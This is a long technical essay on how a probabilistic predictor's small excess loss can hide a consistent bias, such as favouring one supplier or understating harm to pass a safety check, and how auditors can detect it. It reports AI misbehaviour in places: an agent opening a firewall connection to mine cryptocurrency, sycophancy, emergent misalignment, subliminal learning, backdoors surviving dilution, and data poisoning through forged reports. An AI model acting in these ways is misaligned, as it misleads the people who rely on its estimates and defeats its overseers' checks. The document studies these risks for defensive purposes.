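| 0.01 | all | all | 11% |

A developer can reduce these shares by giving safety-relevant queries more weight, but even with all the weight on them, an excess loss of 0.001 nats would still allow the misreport on one query in 880. These figures are worst cases, which assume that none of the excess loss comes from ordinary ignorance. They are a reason for developers to measure the loss on safety-relevant queries separately.

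Real scores vary a great deal between kinds of question. When Dominus sorted ForecastBench's market questions by how certain the market was, the average forecaster's score relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain groups, twice the superforecasters' margin over the market.

Questions about AI progress are a more worrying case, because the errors have mostly gone in one direction. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes AI forecasters as equal to or better than the best humans on ordinary questions, but both have underestimated how fast AI would advance every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. The overall scores did not reveal this consistent error on a whole subject. Some experts see the underestimates as a single large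 miss, since AI capabilities tend to advance together, and nothing suggests that the error served a goal.

### Queries that never get a score

An unscored query adds nothing to the loss, whatever the predictor answers. Many of the most useful forecasts are unscored. Astral Codex Ten's example is how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash. Nobody can score that forecast if the Democrats lose, and even if they win, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Answers to questions about the distant future also arrive too late to use in training.

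On such queries, the only limit on deviations is how the network generalises from scored queries. That limit can be strong because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. A network that has learned to judge a supplier's record will usually apply what it learned to a similar contract that nobody checks. But the loss does not enforce this, and skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025.

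The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to score some of these questions. Researchers can reload a saved game, change exactly one decision and play on, which gives them the true answer to a causal question. This method only works for questions about what happens inside the game.

Bengio and colleagues try to make a predictor's estimates for unscored statements affect its loss indirectly. The predictor must use its estimate of whether a recorded claim is true to explain why someone made it. Suppose the claim is "this action is harmful", its target probability is 0.2, and an author would make it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. The predictor should then give a probability of 0.42 that the author makes the claim. If it instead puts the probability of harm at 0.001, that prediction falls to 0.30, which adds 0.032 nats of loss.

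That is about one twenty-eighth of the 0.88 nats that a direct score would add. The predictor could also avoid the added loss entirely by raising its estimate of how often the author makes this claim falsely from 0.3 to 0.42. Other evidence about the author may contradict that estimate, so the method works best where many recorded claims depend on the same fact. Bengio and colleagues present the broader assumption, that the predictor will generalise from claims to facts in areas with few direct observations, as a hypothesis to test.

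### Noise in the measurement

Sampling noise can also hide a small excess. Suppose a developer measures log loss on 10,000 test questions, and the per-question loss has a standard deviation of 1 nat. The standard error of the average is then 1/√10,000, or 0.01 nats, which is ten times an excess of 0.001 nats. The developer would need four million questions to make that excess twice the standard error, and would also have to know the floor exactly to detect it.

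Comparing two predictors on the same questions takes far fewer questions, because most of the luck affects both equally. If one predictor matches the target and the other has a small excess loss L, the difference between their losses on a question has a standard deviation of about √(2L). For L = 0.001 that is 0.045 nats rather than 1, and 8,000 questions are enough. However, it is hard to find a reference predictor close enough to the target. With an ordinary model as the reference, the developer learns only which model has the lower loss.

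Real forecasting tests are far smaller. The superforecasters' 0.0173 advantage over the market was measured on 57 questions, and Dominus gives a 95 percent interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. That interval extends about 0.017 to either side, and narrowing this margin to 0.001 would take around 16,000 similar questions, if their outcomes were independent.

### Runs that reach the same loss

D'Amour and colleagues showed experimentally that models can have nearly equal scores and still behave differently. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* measures such differences in nats. The researchers combined models by averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling. The combined model had a lower loss than its members had on average, and they call this difference the spread.

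Suppose the target answer is 0.50, and models from two training runs answer 0.45 and 0.55. Each has an excess loss of 0.005 nats. Their combined answer is exactly 0.50, so the spread is also 0.005 nats. If both models answer 0.55 instead, each still has an excess of 0.005 nats, but combining them changes nothing, so the spread is zero. Spread therefore measures only the part of the excess that differs between models and misses the errors they share.

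The study made 72 comparisons between public models. Some paired different generations of a model, while others paired runs that differed only in their random seed, from the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families. In every family, larger models disagreed less, but the disagreement shrank slowly. According to the fitted curves for Delphi, making a model ten times larger cuts its excess loss by 51 percent but the spread between runs by only 37 percent, so as models grow, a larger share of the remaining excess loss depends on which run the developer gets. More data did not reduce the spread much either. In the character-level models, it changed little after an early phase of training.

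Hard-to-predict tokens accounted for a growing share of the disagreement in larger models. The spread could also be several times higher on specialised material, such as music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and computer-checked proofs, than on ordinary text. A developer who compares runs only on ordinary text will underestimate how much they differ on specialised material.

Much of a run's pattern of errors appears to be set early. The researchers took partly trained character-level models and continued training each one several times, with the remaining data in a different order each time. Runs that separated halfway through training had about 63 percent less spread than fully independent runs. For runs that separate with a tenth of training left, the fitted curve gives a reduction of about 82 percent. Changing both the initial weights and the data order produced only about 4 percent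 more spread than changing the initial weights alone.

A developer could use several training runs to guard against bias. If one run happens to favour supplier A and the others do not, combining their predictions weakens the bias, and their disagreement may draw attention to it. This works much less well for models that share most of their training, such as several versions fine-tuned from one base model. If every run favours A, for instance because of skewed records, there will be no disagreement to reveal the bias.

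## What could push a predictor's errors in one direction

An error that favours supplier A adds about as much to the loss as an equal error that favours supplier B. If a predictor's errors consistently favour A, the cause is either chance or something other than the size of the loss.

The natural baseline is luck, meaning that training returns each low-loss network about as often as someone would find it by drawing random weights until a draw fits the data. Enrichment, the factor by which training raises the share of dangerous predictors in a loss band, would then be about 1, and the risk would depend only on how rare dangerous predictors were at initialization.

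### Does training sample at random?

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this with a small random batch of examples at each step. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes the volume hypothesis as the claim that gradient descent finds solutions of a given quality about as often as drawing weights at random would.

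Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested a similar idea on a small image classifier, which only predicts labels. They trained it a million times to distinguish even handwritten digits from odd ones, stopping each run once it classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded how each trained network labelled 100 new images, for which there are about 10³⁰ possible labellings. For comparison, they estimated how often random weights that fit the training images would produce each labelling, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

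The same few tens of labellings made up 90 percent of the probability under both methods. The ratio of a labelling's two probabilities is its enrichment. For the common labellings, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, so training barely changed which common solutions appeared.

On the no-pressure view, dangerous predictors are far too rare for a million runs to find. The published counts suggest that SGD favours labellings more strongly, relative to random drawing, when they are less common. A million random draws produced at most about 1,300 different labellings. The labellings that never appeared have an estimated combined probability of at most about 0.13 percent, using the standard method of dividing the number of labellings seen exactly once by the number of draws. SGD ended on one of these unseen labellings in 2.3 percent of its runs, at least 17 times as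 often as random drawing would.

Another result supports the multiplication that Bengio and colleagues used as an illustration. For both trained and randomly drawn networks, the chance that a network misclassified several test images together was close to the product of the chances that it misclassified each one. But a common cause that affects one network in a million would hardly show up in these counts.

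Later experiments seemed to conflict. Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that random sampling generalised worse than SGD, while Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that it often did as well or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the first study used at most 32 training examples and the second used many more. They tested training set sizes in between, on image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. This let them estimate how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. The table gives their results for one network on handwritten digits, counting only weight settings with a perfect training score.

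| Training images | Test accuracy, random sampling | Test accuracy, gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Across three network designs and two sets of images, the gap was 21 to 30 points with 30 training images and 5 to 14 points with 600. The number of weight settings also drops very steeply as accuracy moves away from the most common value. The networks that gradient descent found were therefore extremely rare among random networks with the same training score.

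Training made high test accuracy vastly more common even though test accuracy never entered the loss, which is a problem for the claim that enrichment stays small when no training signal targets the property. Defenders of the no-pressure view can reply that this happened because the test images resemble the training images, and that nothing comparable links accuracy to supplier A's success. That is a good reply for a specific, unusual goal, but it doesn't settle how much training enriches other properties, especially on safety-relevant queries with few recorded outcomes, which are more like the 30-image case. The networks were also tiny, with at most about 152,000 weights, and Pakman and colleagues do not present them as models of large-scale training.

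The answer also depends on the network's width and depth. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified stand-in for a neural network. They proved that random sampling generalises worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than ignoring the data, and that it generalises better as the network gets deeper, until it does so perfectly. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments. An enrichment factor measured on one architecture may therefore be badly wrong for another.

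### Flat directions and hidden failures

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think real training probably does not sample exactly as Bayesian inference would. They endorse a weaker claim, that the chance of training ending up in one of several separate low-loss regions is roughly proportional to that region's size. Within a region, the steepness of the loss also matters.

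Near a minimum, gradient descent shrinks a deviation by a factor of e^(−ht) after time t, where h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. If the curvature is 1 in most directions and 1/4 in the harm-relevant ones, then by t = 4 deviations in the steep directions have shrunk to 1.8 percent of their original size and those in the flat directions to 37 percent, which is 20 times as large. Among random networks with equal loss, deviations in the flat directions would typically be only twice as large as those in the steep ones. Stopping training early can therefore make networks with large harm-relevant errors more common, even though no training signal refers to harm. But early stopping doesn't favour either sign, because each error keeps the sign it had at initialization, so as many runs should favour supplier B as supplier A.

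Scherlis and Belrose also estimated how much of the space of possible weights particular networks occupy. For Pythia 31M, a small language model trained only to predict text, they estimated the chance that random weights would come within 0.01 nats of its behaviour at about one in 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. They also compared two image classifiers, one of which had an extra training term that made it fail on a set of held-out images while still fitting the training images. The classifier with the hidden failure occupied a smaller volume, which fits the no-pressure view. But its failure was crude, and a bias confined to a few kinds of query might reduce the volume much less. Scherlis and Belrose also don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

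Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, makes the link between volume and selection exact for Bayesian inference. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains it with the learning coefficient, λ. The volume of weight settings with excess loss below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ when ε gets small. For example, if the excess loss is w² for a single weight w, those settings form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. After n training examples, a group of solutions that all fit perfectly keeps a share of the posterior roughly proportional to n^(−λ). If a hidden exception raises λ by 1, a million examples cut the relative weight of solutions with that exception by a factor of one million.

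If gradient descent followed the same rule, that would strongly support the no-pressure view. Levine says whether it does is a "central open question", and *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little prior reason to expect practical training methods to favour the same solutions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which SGD does approximate Bayesian sampling, including very small steps and gradient noise that changes slowly as the weights change. Levine also points out that even if the rule holds, the solution with the smallest λ could be a shortcut that fails outside the training data.

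### Six ways to select a direction

None of this makes training favor one outcome over another. The table lists six things that could and shows whether consequence-invariant training rules out each one.

| Possible push | What sets the direction | Does consequence-invariant training exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for effects on users | What users reward | Yes |
| Imitation of goals in human text | What the writers wanted | No |
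| Choosing a saved version by its results in use | What the chooser measures | Yes |
| Retraining on data that earlier answers influenced | Which outcomes people observe | Only within one training run |
| Outcomes that depend on the prediction | Which forecasts fulfil themselves | Only within one training run |
| Deliberate poisoning | What the attacker wants | No |

### Rewarding users' reactions

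Developers turn language models into assistants through post-training, which usually includes reinforcement learning on people's ratings of answers. They can add the KL penalty that Kwa and colleagues studied, which subtracts β from the reward for each nat of divergence from the original model. The model that best balances reward against this penalty gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, with the results rescaled to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question, this shifts the log-odds of "yes" by the reward for "yes" minus the reward for "no", all divided by β.

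If raters score hopeful answers 0.02 higher and β is 0.1, the log-odds shift by 0.2 on every question where raters have this preference, so a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.55. That adds about 0.005 nats to the log loss of each such answer. In the purchasing example, the shift would flip nearly every case with a target between 0.45 and 0.50, or about 50,000 decisions a year.

Bengio and colleagues point to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, as a current example of misalignment. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* argues more broadly that post-training strengthens goal-directed behaviour nobody designed. It cites a 2024 paper by Margaret Li and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning makes a model more coherent as an agent but less faithful as a predictor of human text. *Goals Without Authors* also gives the example of an Alibaba agent that opened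 a connection through the company's firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

These examples involve fine-tuned assistants acting as agents. They show unwanted goal-directed behaviour but don't measure bias in probabilities, and LawZero acknowledges that such studies often leave the cause open. The push in one direction comes from rewarding how people respond to the answer, not from reinforcement learning itself. A reward equal to the negative Brier score on events the forecaster can't influence still favours the honest probability.

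### Imitating people who want something

LawZero traces the goals themselves to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate human text, so this source of bias also affects text predictors that have had no post-training.

A proper loss doesn't correct bias in the training text, because a model that imitates biased text faithfully also predicts it accurately. Suppose 30 percent of the documents that discuss supplier A's chances come from its sales staff, who put them at 0.9, and the rest come from neutral observers, who put them at 0.5. The average stated probability is 0.62. A model that reproduces this mixture has no excess loss on the text, but if the neutral observers are right, its average answer is 12 percentage points too high as a forecast.

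The bias is in the target distribution, so better training makes the model reproduce it more exactly. The Scientist AI design is meant to avoid this by recording the sales staff's figures as claims, not as facts.

### Choosing among saved versions

Developers save versions of a network, called checkpoints, during training and often train several networks in parallel. If they choose among these by their results in use, they can select for effects that no training step rewarded, though only to a strictly limited extent.

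Let each of k independent candidates have a probability p of being dangerous. The chosen candidate can be dangerous only if at least one of them is, so

chance that the choice is dangerous ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^k ≤ kp.

Even someone who deliberately picked the most dangerous of k candidates could raise the probability by a factor of at most k. With p at three in a million and 100 candidates, the limit is three in 10,000. The kp limit doesn't require independence, so it also covers checkpoints from a single run, provided each has a probability of at most p. Choosing among 100 candidates adds at most ln 100, or 4.6, to the exponent in Bengio and colleagues' geometric bound, a negligible amount beside the 1,957 in the earlier worked example.

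The limit gives little protection against biases that are already common among the candidates. If the candidates' average bias towards supplier A is normally distributed across runs, the most favourable to A of 100 candidates will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Someone who kept the candidate under which A won the most contracts would get a noticeably biased predictor without needing a rare candidate.

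Repeated selection also weakens the limit. If developers keep the best of ten versions, train ten variants of it and choose again, the limit can grow tenfold with every round and reach 10²⁰ after 20 rounds.

Reinforcement learning can take this much further, with no fixed cap. If each update raises the odds of a rewarded behaviour by 10 percent, 145 updates raise them about a millionfold. Training can also build up a pattern piece by piece. In Bengio's estimate for Go, a random player had a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of finding 100 good moves in a row, but a learner that got credit for each good move separately could find all 100 in about 10,000 tries. Choosing among finished checkpoints can't build up a pattern this way, because it compares only whole predictors.

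### Retraining on a record that earlier answers shaped

The purchasing departments learn how a contract turned out only if they signed it. If many kinds of contract all have a true success rate of 0.50, and the first predictor rates half of them at 0.54 and the other half at 0.46, its average deviation is zero. The departments sign the contracts rated 0.54, see half of them finish late, and retraining corrects those estimates to 0.50. The other estimates stay at 0.46 because the departments never sign those contracts. The average deviation is now −0.02, and every remaining error is an underestimate.

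The pessimism came from which outcomes the departments could observe, not from any training signal that rewarded it, and it hurts whichever suppliers the first version happened to underrate. In the safety variant, the same process favours caution, because actions that the check wrongly blocks stay blocked, while those it wrongly allows can reveal their harm. Wrongly allowed actions may still take time to correct. If such an action has a 20 percent risk of harm, about four in five will cause none and appear to confirm that the check was right.

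Developers can also create a feedback loop by using a predictor's old answers as labels for its successor. Suppose a share s of the labels are old answers, the rest are real outcomes, and each round of training adds a bias of 0.01. Roughly sb of an old bias b then carries over, so the bias levels off where b = sb + 0.01, or b = 0.01/(1 − s). That is 0.02 if half the labels are old answers and 0.10 if 90 percent are.

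Bengio and colleagues note that the current run gives no reward for influencing the data of later runs, which removes one reason for a predictor to steer what people record. Both of these loops can occur without such a reward, so consequence-invariant training within each run doesn't prevent them.

### Outcomes that depend on the prediction

Forecasts can also directly change the events they predict. Suppose departments give more help to suppliers that the predictor rates highly, so that the chance of success is q(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p when the predictor publishes a forecast of p. Only a forecast of 0.60 is accurate once published, because q(0.60) = 0.60.

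The slope of the expected log loss now has two parts:

(p − q) / (p(1 − p)) − q′(p) ln(p/(1 − p)).

The first part is the ordinary slope, which is zero when the answer is accurate. The second part appears because changing the answer changes the event's probability, at a rate q′(p), which is 0.5 here. At p = 0.60, the first part is zero and the second is −0.20, so a higher answer would score better. The best-scoring answer is about 0.82, but it produces a true success rate of only 0.71. When a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the second part always pushes the answer away from 0.5, because near-certain events are easier to predict.

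Ordinary training on recorded outcomes never computes the second part, because it treats each outcome as fixed. In this example, repeated retraining on new records settles at 0.60. The second part comes in when developers compare predictors by their scores after release, whether through reinforcement learning or by choosing among checkpoints. Training on past data is safer here than the toy simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues might suggest, because their forecasters optimised the score with their own influence included.

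Bayesian updating on such outcomes can also go wrong because it favours hypotheses that predict better than their rivals, which need not be the ones that make events easier to predict overall. If a hypothesis influences events through the published answers, and only that hypothesis anticipates the result, it gains weight relative to all the others. If it gives each of those events a probability of 0.9 and the others give 0.5, its relative weight grows by a factor of 1.8 per event, and by more than a million after 24 events. This requires that individual hypotheses can influence events and that the predictor updates on those events, so it does not happen to a predictor trained once on a fixed record.

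### Narrow training that changes many answers

All these pushes matter more if a small change to a network can shift thousands of answers together. Two groups of experiments bear on this, both on fine-tuned assistants rather than pure predictors.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. The model then behaved harmfully on unrelated prompts, an effect they called emergent misalignment. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports a rate of about 20 percent for GPT-4o and 50 percent for its successor, GPT-4.1. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41 percent. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell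 from 56 to 46 percent.

The evidence about causes is especially relevant to the single-goal view. The survey describes a fine-tuned assistant in which one direction in the network's activations controlled the effect. Adding that direction to the original assistant misaligned up to half its answers, and removing it from the fine-tuned version eliminated the misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes further work by the same group, who found nearly the same direction after fine-tuning on different narrow datasets. They argue that gradient descent learns the broad change because it is easier to learn than the narrow one.

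These results are evidence of the kind of common cause that makes it misleading to multiply separate probabilities. Emergent misalignment doesn't require harmful training data. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, other researchers have produced it by rewarding behaviour with no harmful content, and it has also appeared when models learned to exploit flaws in their reward.

Still, emergent misalignment differs greatly from a selective bias on close calls, because it is broad and conspicuous. A proper loss on the affected questions would penalize it. It may also depend on what assistants learn from human text. The survey mentions an internal feature that represents a persona, or kind of character, and controls the effect. A predictor that treats text as evidence about who wrote it might represent the same character without answering as that character, but the experiments on assistants did not test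 this.

The other group of experiments concerns subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the researchers prompted one model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model on the numbers, which never mentioned the trait. The second model sometimes acquired the trait anyway, and displayed it even when the question wasn't about its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and an open assistant from Alibaba's Qwen family, and another team found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

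If this happened with forecasts, labels from an old predictor could pass on its bias towards supplier A even if none of the labels concerned A. But the effect may be narrower than it first appeared. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small additions to a network's weights. The paper examines open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

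### Poisoned data

An attacker can try to choose the direction of the bias by planting examples in the training data. Screening each example for harmful content might not catch them. In the subliminal-learning experiments, models picked up a trait from training on strings of numbers that contained no reference to it.

Adding clean data might not remove the bias either. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on models that misbehave only in response to certain keywords or contexts. Diluting the training data, or training further on harmless data, hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training data.

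That work concerned fine-tuned language models, not forecasting systems. But if an attacker did bias a predictor in this way, the rarity of such predictors at initialization would give no protection, because the attacker would be selecting for the bias.

Bengio and colleagues expect their design to offer partial protection, because a poisoned record counts only as evidence that some source made a claim. The amount of protection depends on whether the predictor recognises that the records have a common origin. In the earlier example, an author was three times as likely to call an action harmful if it was harmful, so each report tripled the odds. An attacker who wants a safe action blocked could forge three such reports. If the target probability of harm is 0.20, a predictor that treats the reports as independent would raise it to 0.87. If the predictor recognises that one forger wrote all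 three, the probability should barely change.

### Telling a model what its estimates are for

The wording of a prompt can also push a predictor's errors in one direction, with no change to the weights. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a fine-tuned assistant from OpenAI, transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls and asked it to score each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. They compared this prompt with a version that added one sentence saying the score would later help predict the company's monthly share returns.

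The extra sentence shifted the scores towards the stated use, even though they were supposed to depend only on the company's sentiment. The researchers checked this by sorting companies by score and comparing the returns of the top fifth with those of the bottom fifth. For months before October 2023, when the model's training data ended, scores from the prompt that disclosed the purpose separated high-return companies from low-return ones better than scores from the neutral prompt did. After that date, the advantage disappeared. The researchers found the same kind of bias when they asked for a score of competitive pressure and disclosed that it would help predict earnings.

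Cao and colleagues conclude that telling the model the purpose led it to draw on patterns from its training that were related to later returns. In a test on old data, such a bias looks like an improvement, so a developer might choose the prompt that causes it. The experiment shows that one shared cue can shift many estimates in the same direction. It doesn't show a hidden goal, since the researchers supplied the purpose, and a predictor trained only to estimate probabilities might react differently.

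The departments could leave the purpose out of the question when they ask for supplier forecasts. This is harder for a safety check, because the question has to be whether releasing a particular answer would cause harm, and that reveals what the estimate is for.

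## Finding a consistent bias when outcomes are known

In the purchasing example, a predictor that raised its predicted probabilities by 0.02 only for cases just below the signing threshold changed the average Brier score far less than chance does in a year. But if an auditor could identify the 20,000 contracts whose probabilities were raised that year, the auditor would find that suppliers finished them on time 2 percentage points less often than predicted. The standard error of a success rate measured on 20,000 such contracts is about 0.35 points, so the shortfall would be more than five standard errors.

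The Brier score squares the deviation, but the average error includes it unsquared. Leaving out the cases where the predictor is exact also removes most of the noise.

### Each nat of loss is a nat of evidence

Suppose the true chance of "yes" is q and the predictor answers p. After a "yes", the likelihood ratio in favour of q over p is q/p, and after a "no" it is (1 − q)/(1 − p). Taking logarithms lets the evidence from separate outcomes add up. As Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, point out, the logarithm of this ratio is exactly the difference between the two log losses. If q is right, an outcome therefore gives on average

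q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

nats of evidence, which is the formula for excess log loss. A deviation provides as much evidence per outcome as it costs, at least to an auditor who knows which deviation to look for. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) proves that no test in a broad class, those that stay valid whenever the auditor stops, gathers evidence at a faster rate in the long run.

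Answering 0.55 when the true chance is 0.50 adds 0.005 nats to the expected loss per outcome, which is also the average evidence of bias that each outcome gives an auditor. An auditor who starts from even odds needs 6.9 nats to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 that the bias exists. That takes about 1,400 outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of about 700. An auditor who starts by giving the bias a one-in-a-million chance needs another 13.8 nats, or about 2,800 more outcomes.

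The Bayesian limit would allow 83 years of favouring supplier A on close calls, at 8.3 nats a year, but an auditor who suspected exactly this pattern would reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in about ten months. Larger errors are much easier to find. Reporting a 20 percent risk of harm as 0.9 percent adds an average of 0.45 nats of loss per report, so about 15 outcomes are enough to reach the same odds.

### Testing the average error

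Auditors rarely know the exact deviation in advance, but they can use a simpler test that doesn't require it. They subtract each outcome (1 or 0) from the predictor's answer and average the differences over the suspected cases. Without a bias, the average should be close to zero. Its standard error is √(v/n), where n is the number of outcomes and v is the average of q(1 − q). A bias of d reaches three standard errors when n = 9v/d².

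If the target's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, v is 1/6. For close calls it is 1/4.

| Bias | Outcomes needed among affected cases | Outcomes needed overall | Overall, for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 on every answer | 3,750 | 3,750 | 7,600 |
| 0.02 on the 2% of cases just below the threshold | 5,600 | 280,000 | 570,000 |

The sample sizes in the two middle columns give only a 50 percent chance of detection, because the expected error is exactly three standard errors and half of all results will fall below that by chance. But 3,750 outcomes is still far fewer than the roughly 2.2 million needed for the uniform bias to raise the average Brier score by three standard errors.

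The second row assumes that the auditor can tell which cases the predictor lifted. An auditor who can't must test all the answers between 0.50 and 0.52, where the lifted cases are mixed with an equal number that belong there. The average error in that range is only 0.01, so the auditor needs 22,500 outcomes from it, or about 560,000 overall. If a second predictor without the bias is available, the auditor could use it to pick out the cases that it rates below 0.50.

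### Calibration within groups

Sorting cases by who benefits makes favouritism easier to see. Suppose the predictor moves its answers on 5,000 of supplier A's cases from between 0.45 and 0.50 to just above 0.50. Among all answers between 0.50 and 0.51, the average error over a year is about two standard errors, which might be luck. Among supplier A's answers in the same range, it is 3.2 standard errors. Across all 100,000 of A's answers, it is only about one standard error, because the other 95,000 are exact.

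Multicalibration generalises this check by requiring calibration within every group in a chosen collection, where the groups may overlap. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital risk score that is calibrated for patients as a whole but too high for older patients and too low for those from one clinic. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea and proved that, for any collection of large groups, some multicalibrated predictor is only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

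In the usual method, an auditing program looks for the group and range of answers with the worst error, a second program corrects the predictor there, and the two repeat this until no large error remains. If a share s of all cases has an average error of d, subtracting d from those answers lowers the average Brier score by s·d², so the search has to end. A predictor with an excess Brier score of 0.01 has room for at most 1,250 corrections as large as the one for the cases just below the threshold. If an auditor can locate a bias, a developer can remove it and make the predictor more accurate.

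Guaranteeing calibration across many groups takes far more data than testing for one suspected bias. Learning a predictor with multicalibration error ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ outcomes, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration, according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026). For ε = 0.01, that is a million outcomes instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Adding groups raises the number needed only logarithmically.

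The standard definition also multiplies a group's average error by the group's share of all cases. Supplier A's 5,000 contracts make up 0.5% of cases and have an average error of 0.025, so their weighted error is 0.025 × 0.005, or 0.000125. A predictor could therefore meet a standard of 0.01 and still favour A in this way every year. At a standard of 0.000125, the 1/ε³ rule gives about 500 billion outcomes, while the directed test detected the same bias within a year.

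Computation is also an obstacle when the collection has too many groups to check one by one. Okoroafor proves that for some collections, even approximating a given predictor's multicalibration error is NP-hard, so a fast method would also give fast methods for many problems that have no known one. Training a new multicalibrated predictor can therefore be easier than checking an existing one. A stricter standard, which lets the auditor choose a different group for each answer, is easier to check. The hardness result concerns worst cases, and a list of 1,000 suppliers can be checked one by one. But the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes that define them, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantees cover only groups that someone specified or that the auditing program found.

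*Loss Minimization Through the Lens Of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a broader way to think about such checks. We can draw simulated outcomes from the predictor's probabilities and test whether a program can distinguish them from the real ones. The program could count how many of supplier A's marginal contracts finish late, or compute anything else that would differ if the predictor were biased.

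### Predicting the predictor's loss

Auditors can search for badly predicted groups without listing them in advance, by training a second model to predict the first model's loss. In *When Does a Predictor Know Its Own Loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues prove that such loss prediction is closely tied to multicalibration.

Any probability implies an estimate of its own loss. If an answer of p is correct, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), so an answer of 0.2 implies a score of 0.16. If the predictor answers 0.2 on some group of questions but the event happens 30 percent of the time, its average score on that group is 0.22. A second model given both the question and the answer could learn to predict 0.22 for that group, which is a more accurate estimate of the loss than the 0.16 implied by the predictor's answer.

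Gollakota and colleagues measure this improvement as a reduction in squared error and call it the second model's advantage. They prove that an advantage of α implies a multicalibration violation of at least α/2. Conversely, a suitably weighted violation of size β allows a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β². Beating the stated uncertainty is therefore about as hard as finding a miscalibrated group. The auditor can also look for such a group where the two loss estimates differ.

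The experiments used two sets of banking data, six kinds of predictor and four kinds of loss-predicting model. The advantage grew with the predictor's worst calibration error in any of the 13 or 15 groups tested. It was negligible for well-calibrated predictors, even within groups.

The weighting matters a great deal for the purchasing example. If the true chance is q, the expected Brier score of an answer p is

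p(1 − p) + (q − p)(1 − 2p).

The second term is the part a loss predictor can detect, and it vanishes at p = 0.5, where the score is 0.25 whatever the outcome. If the predictor outputs 0.51 for a contract with a true chance of 0.475, the implied and actual scores differ by only 0.0007. The method can therefore barely detect a bias on close calls. Log loss doesn't help, because its blind spot is also at 0.5. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several proper losses with different blind spots.

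The method works much better for the safety variant. Answers of 0.9 percent should have an average Brier score of 0.009 if they are accurate, but if the true risk is 20 percent, the average is 0.196, about 22 times as high.

### Monitoring without a fixed sample size

The departments learn outcomes one contract at a time, and an auditor will want to look at them before the year ends, but ordinary significance tests assume a sample size chosen in advance. In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) simulated an analyst comparing two forecasters over 600 outcomes with a test meant to give false alarms 5 percent of the time. When the analyst also checked after 150, 300 and 450 outcomes and stopped at the first significant result, the false alarm rate rose to 12 percent.

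Their alternative treats the test as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on each outcome, at odds that would be fair if the predictor were right. Suppose the predictor gives a supplier a 0.55 chance of finishing a contract on time, and the auditor suspects the chance is 0.50. The bet multiplies the auditor's money by 0.50/0.55, or 0.91, if the supplier finishes on time, and by 0.50/0.45, or 1.11, if not. If 0.55 is correct, the multiplier averages exactly 1. Statisticians call the resulting sum an e-value, a quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are sound.

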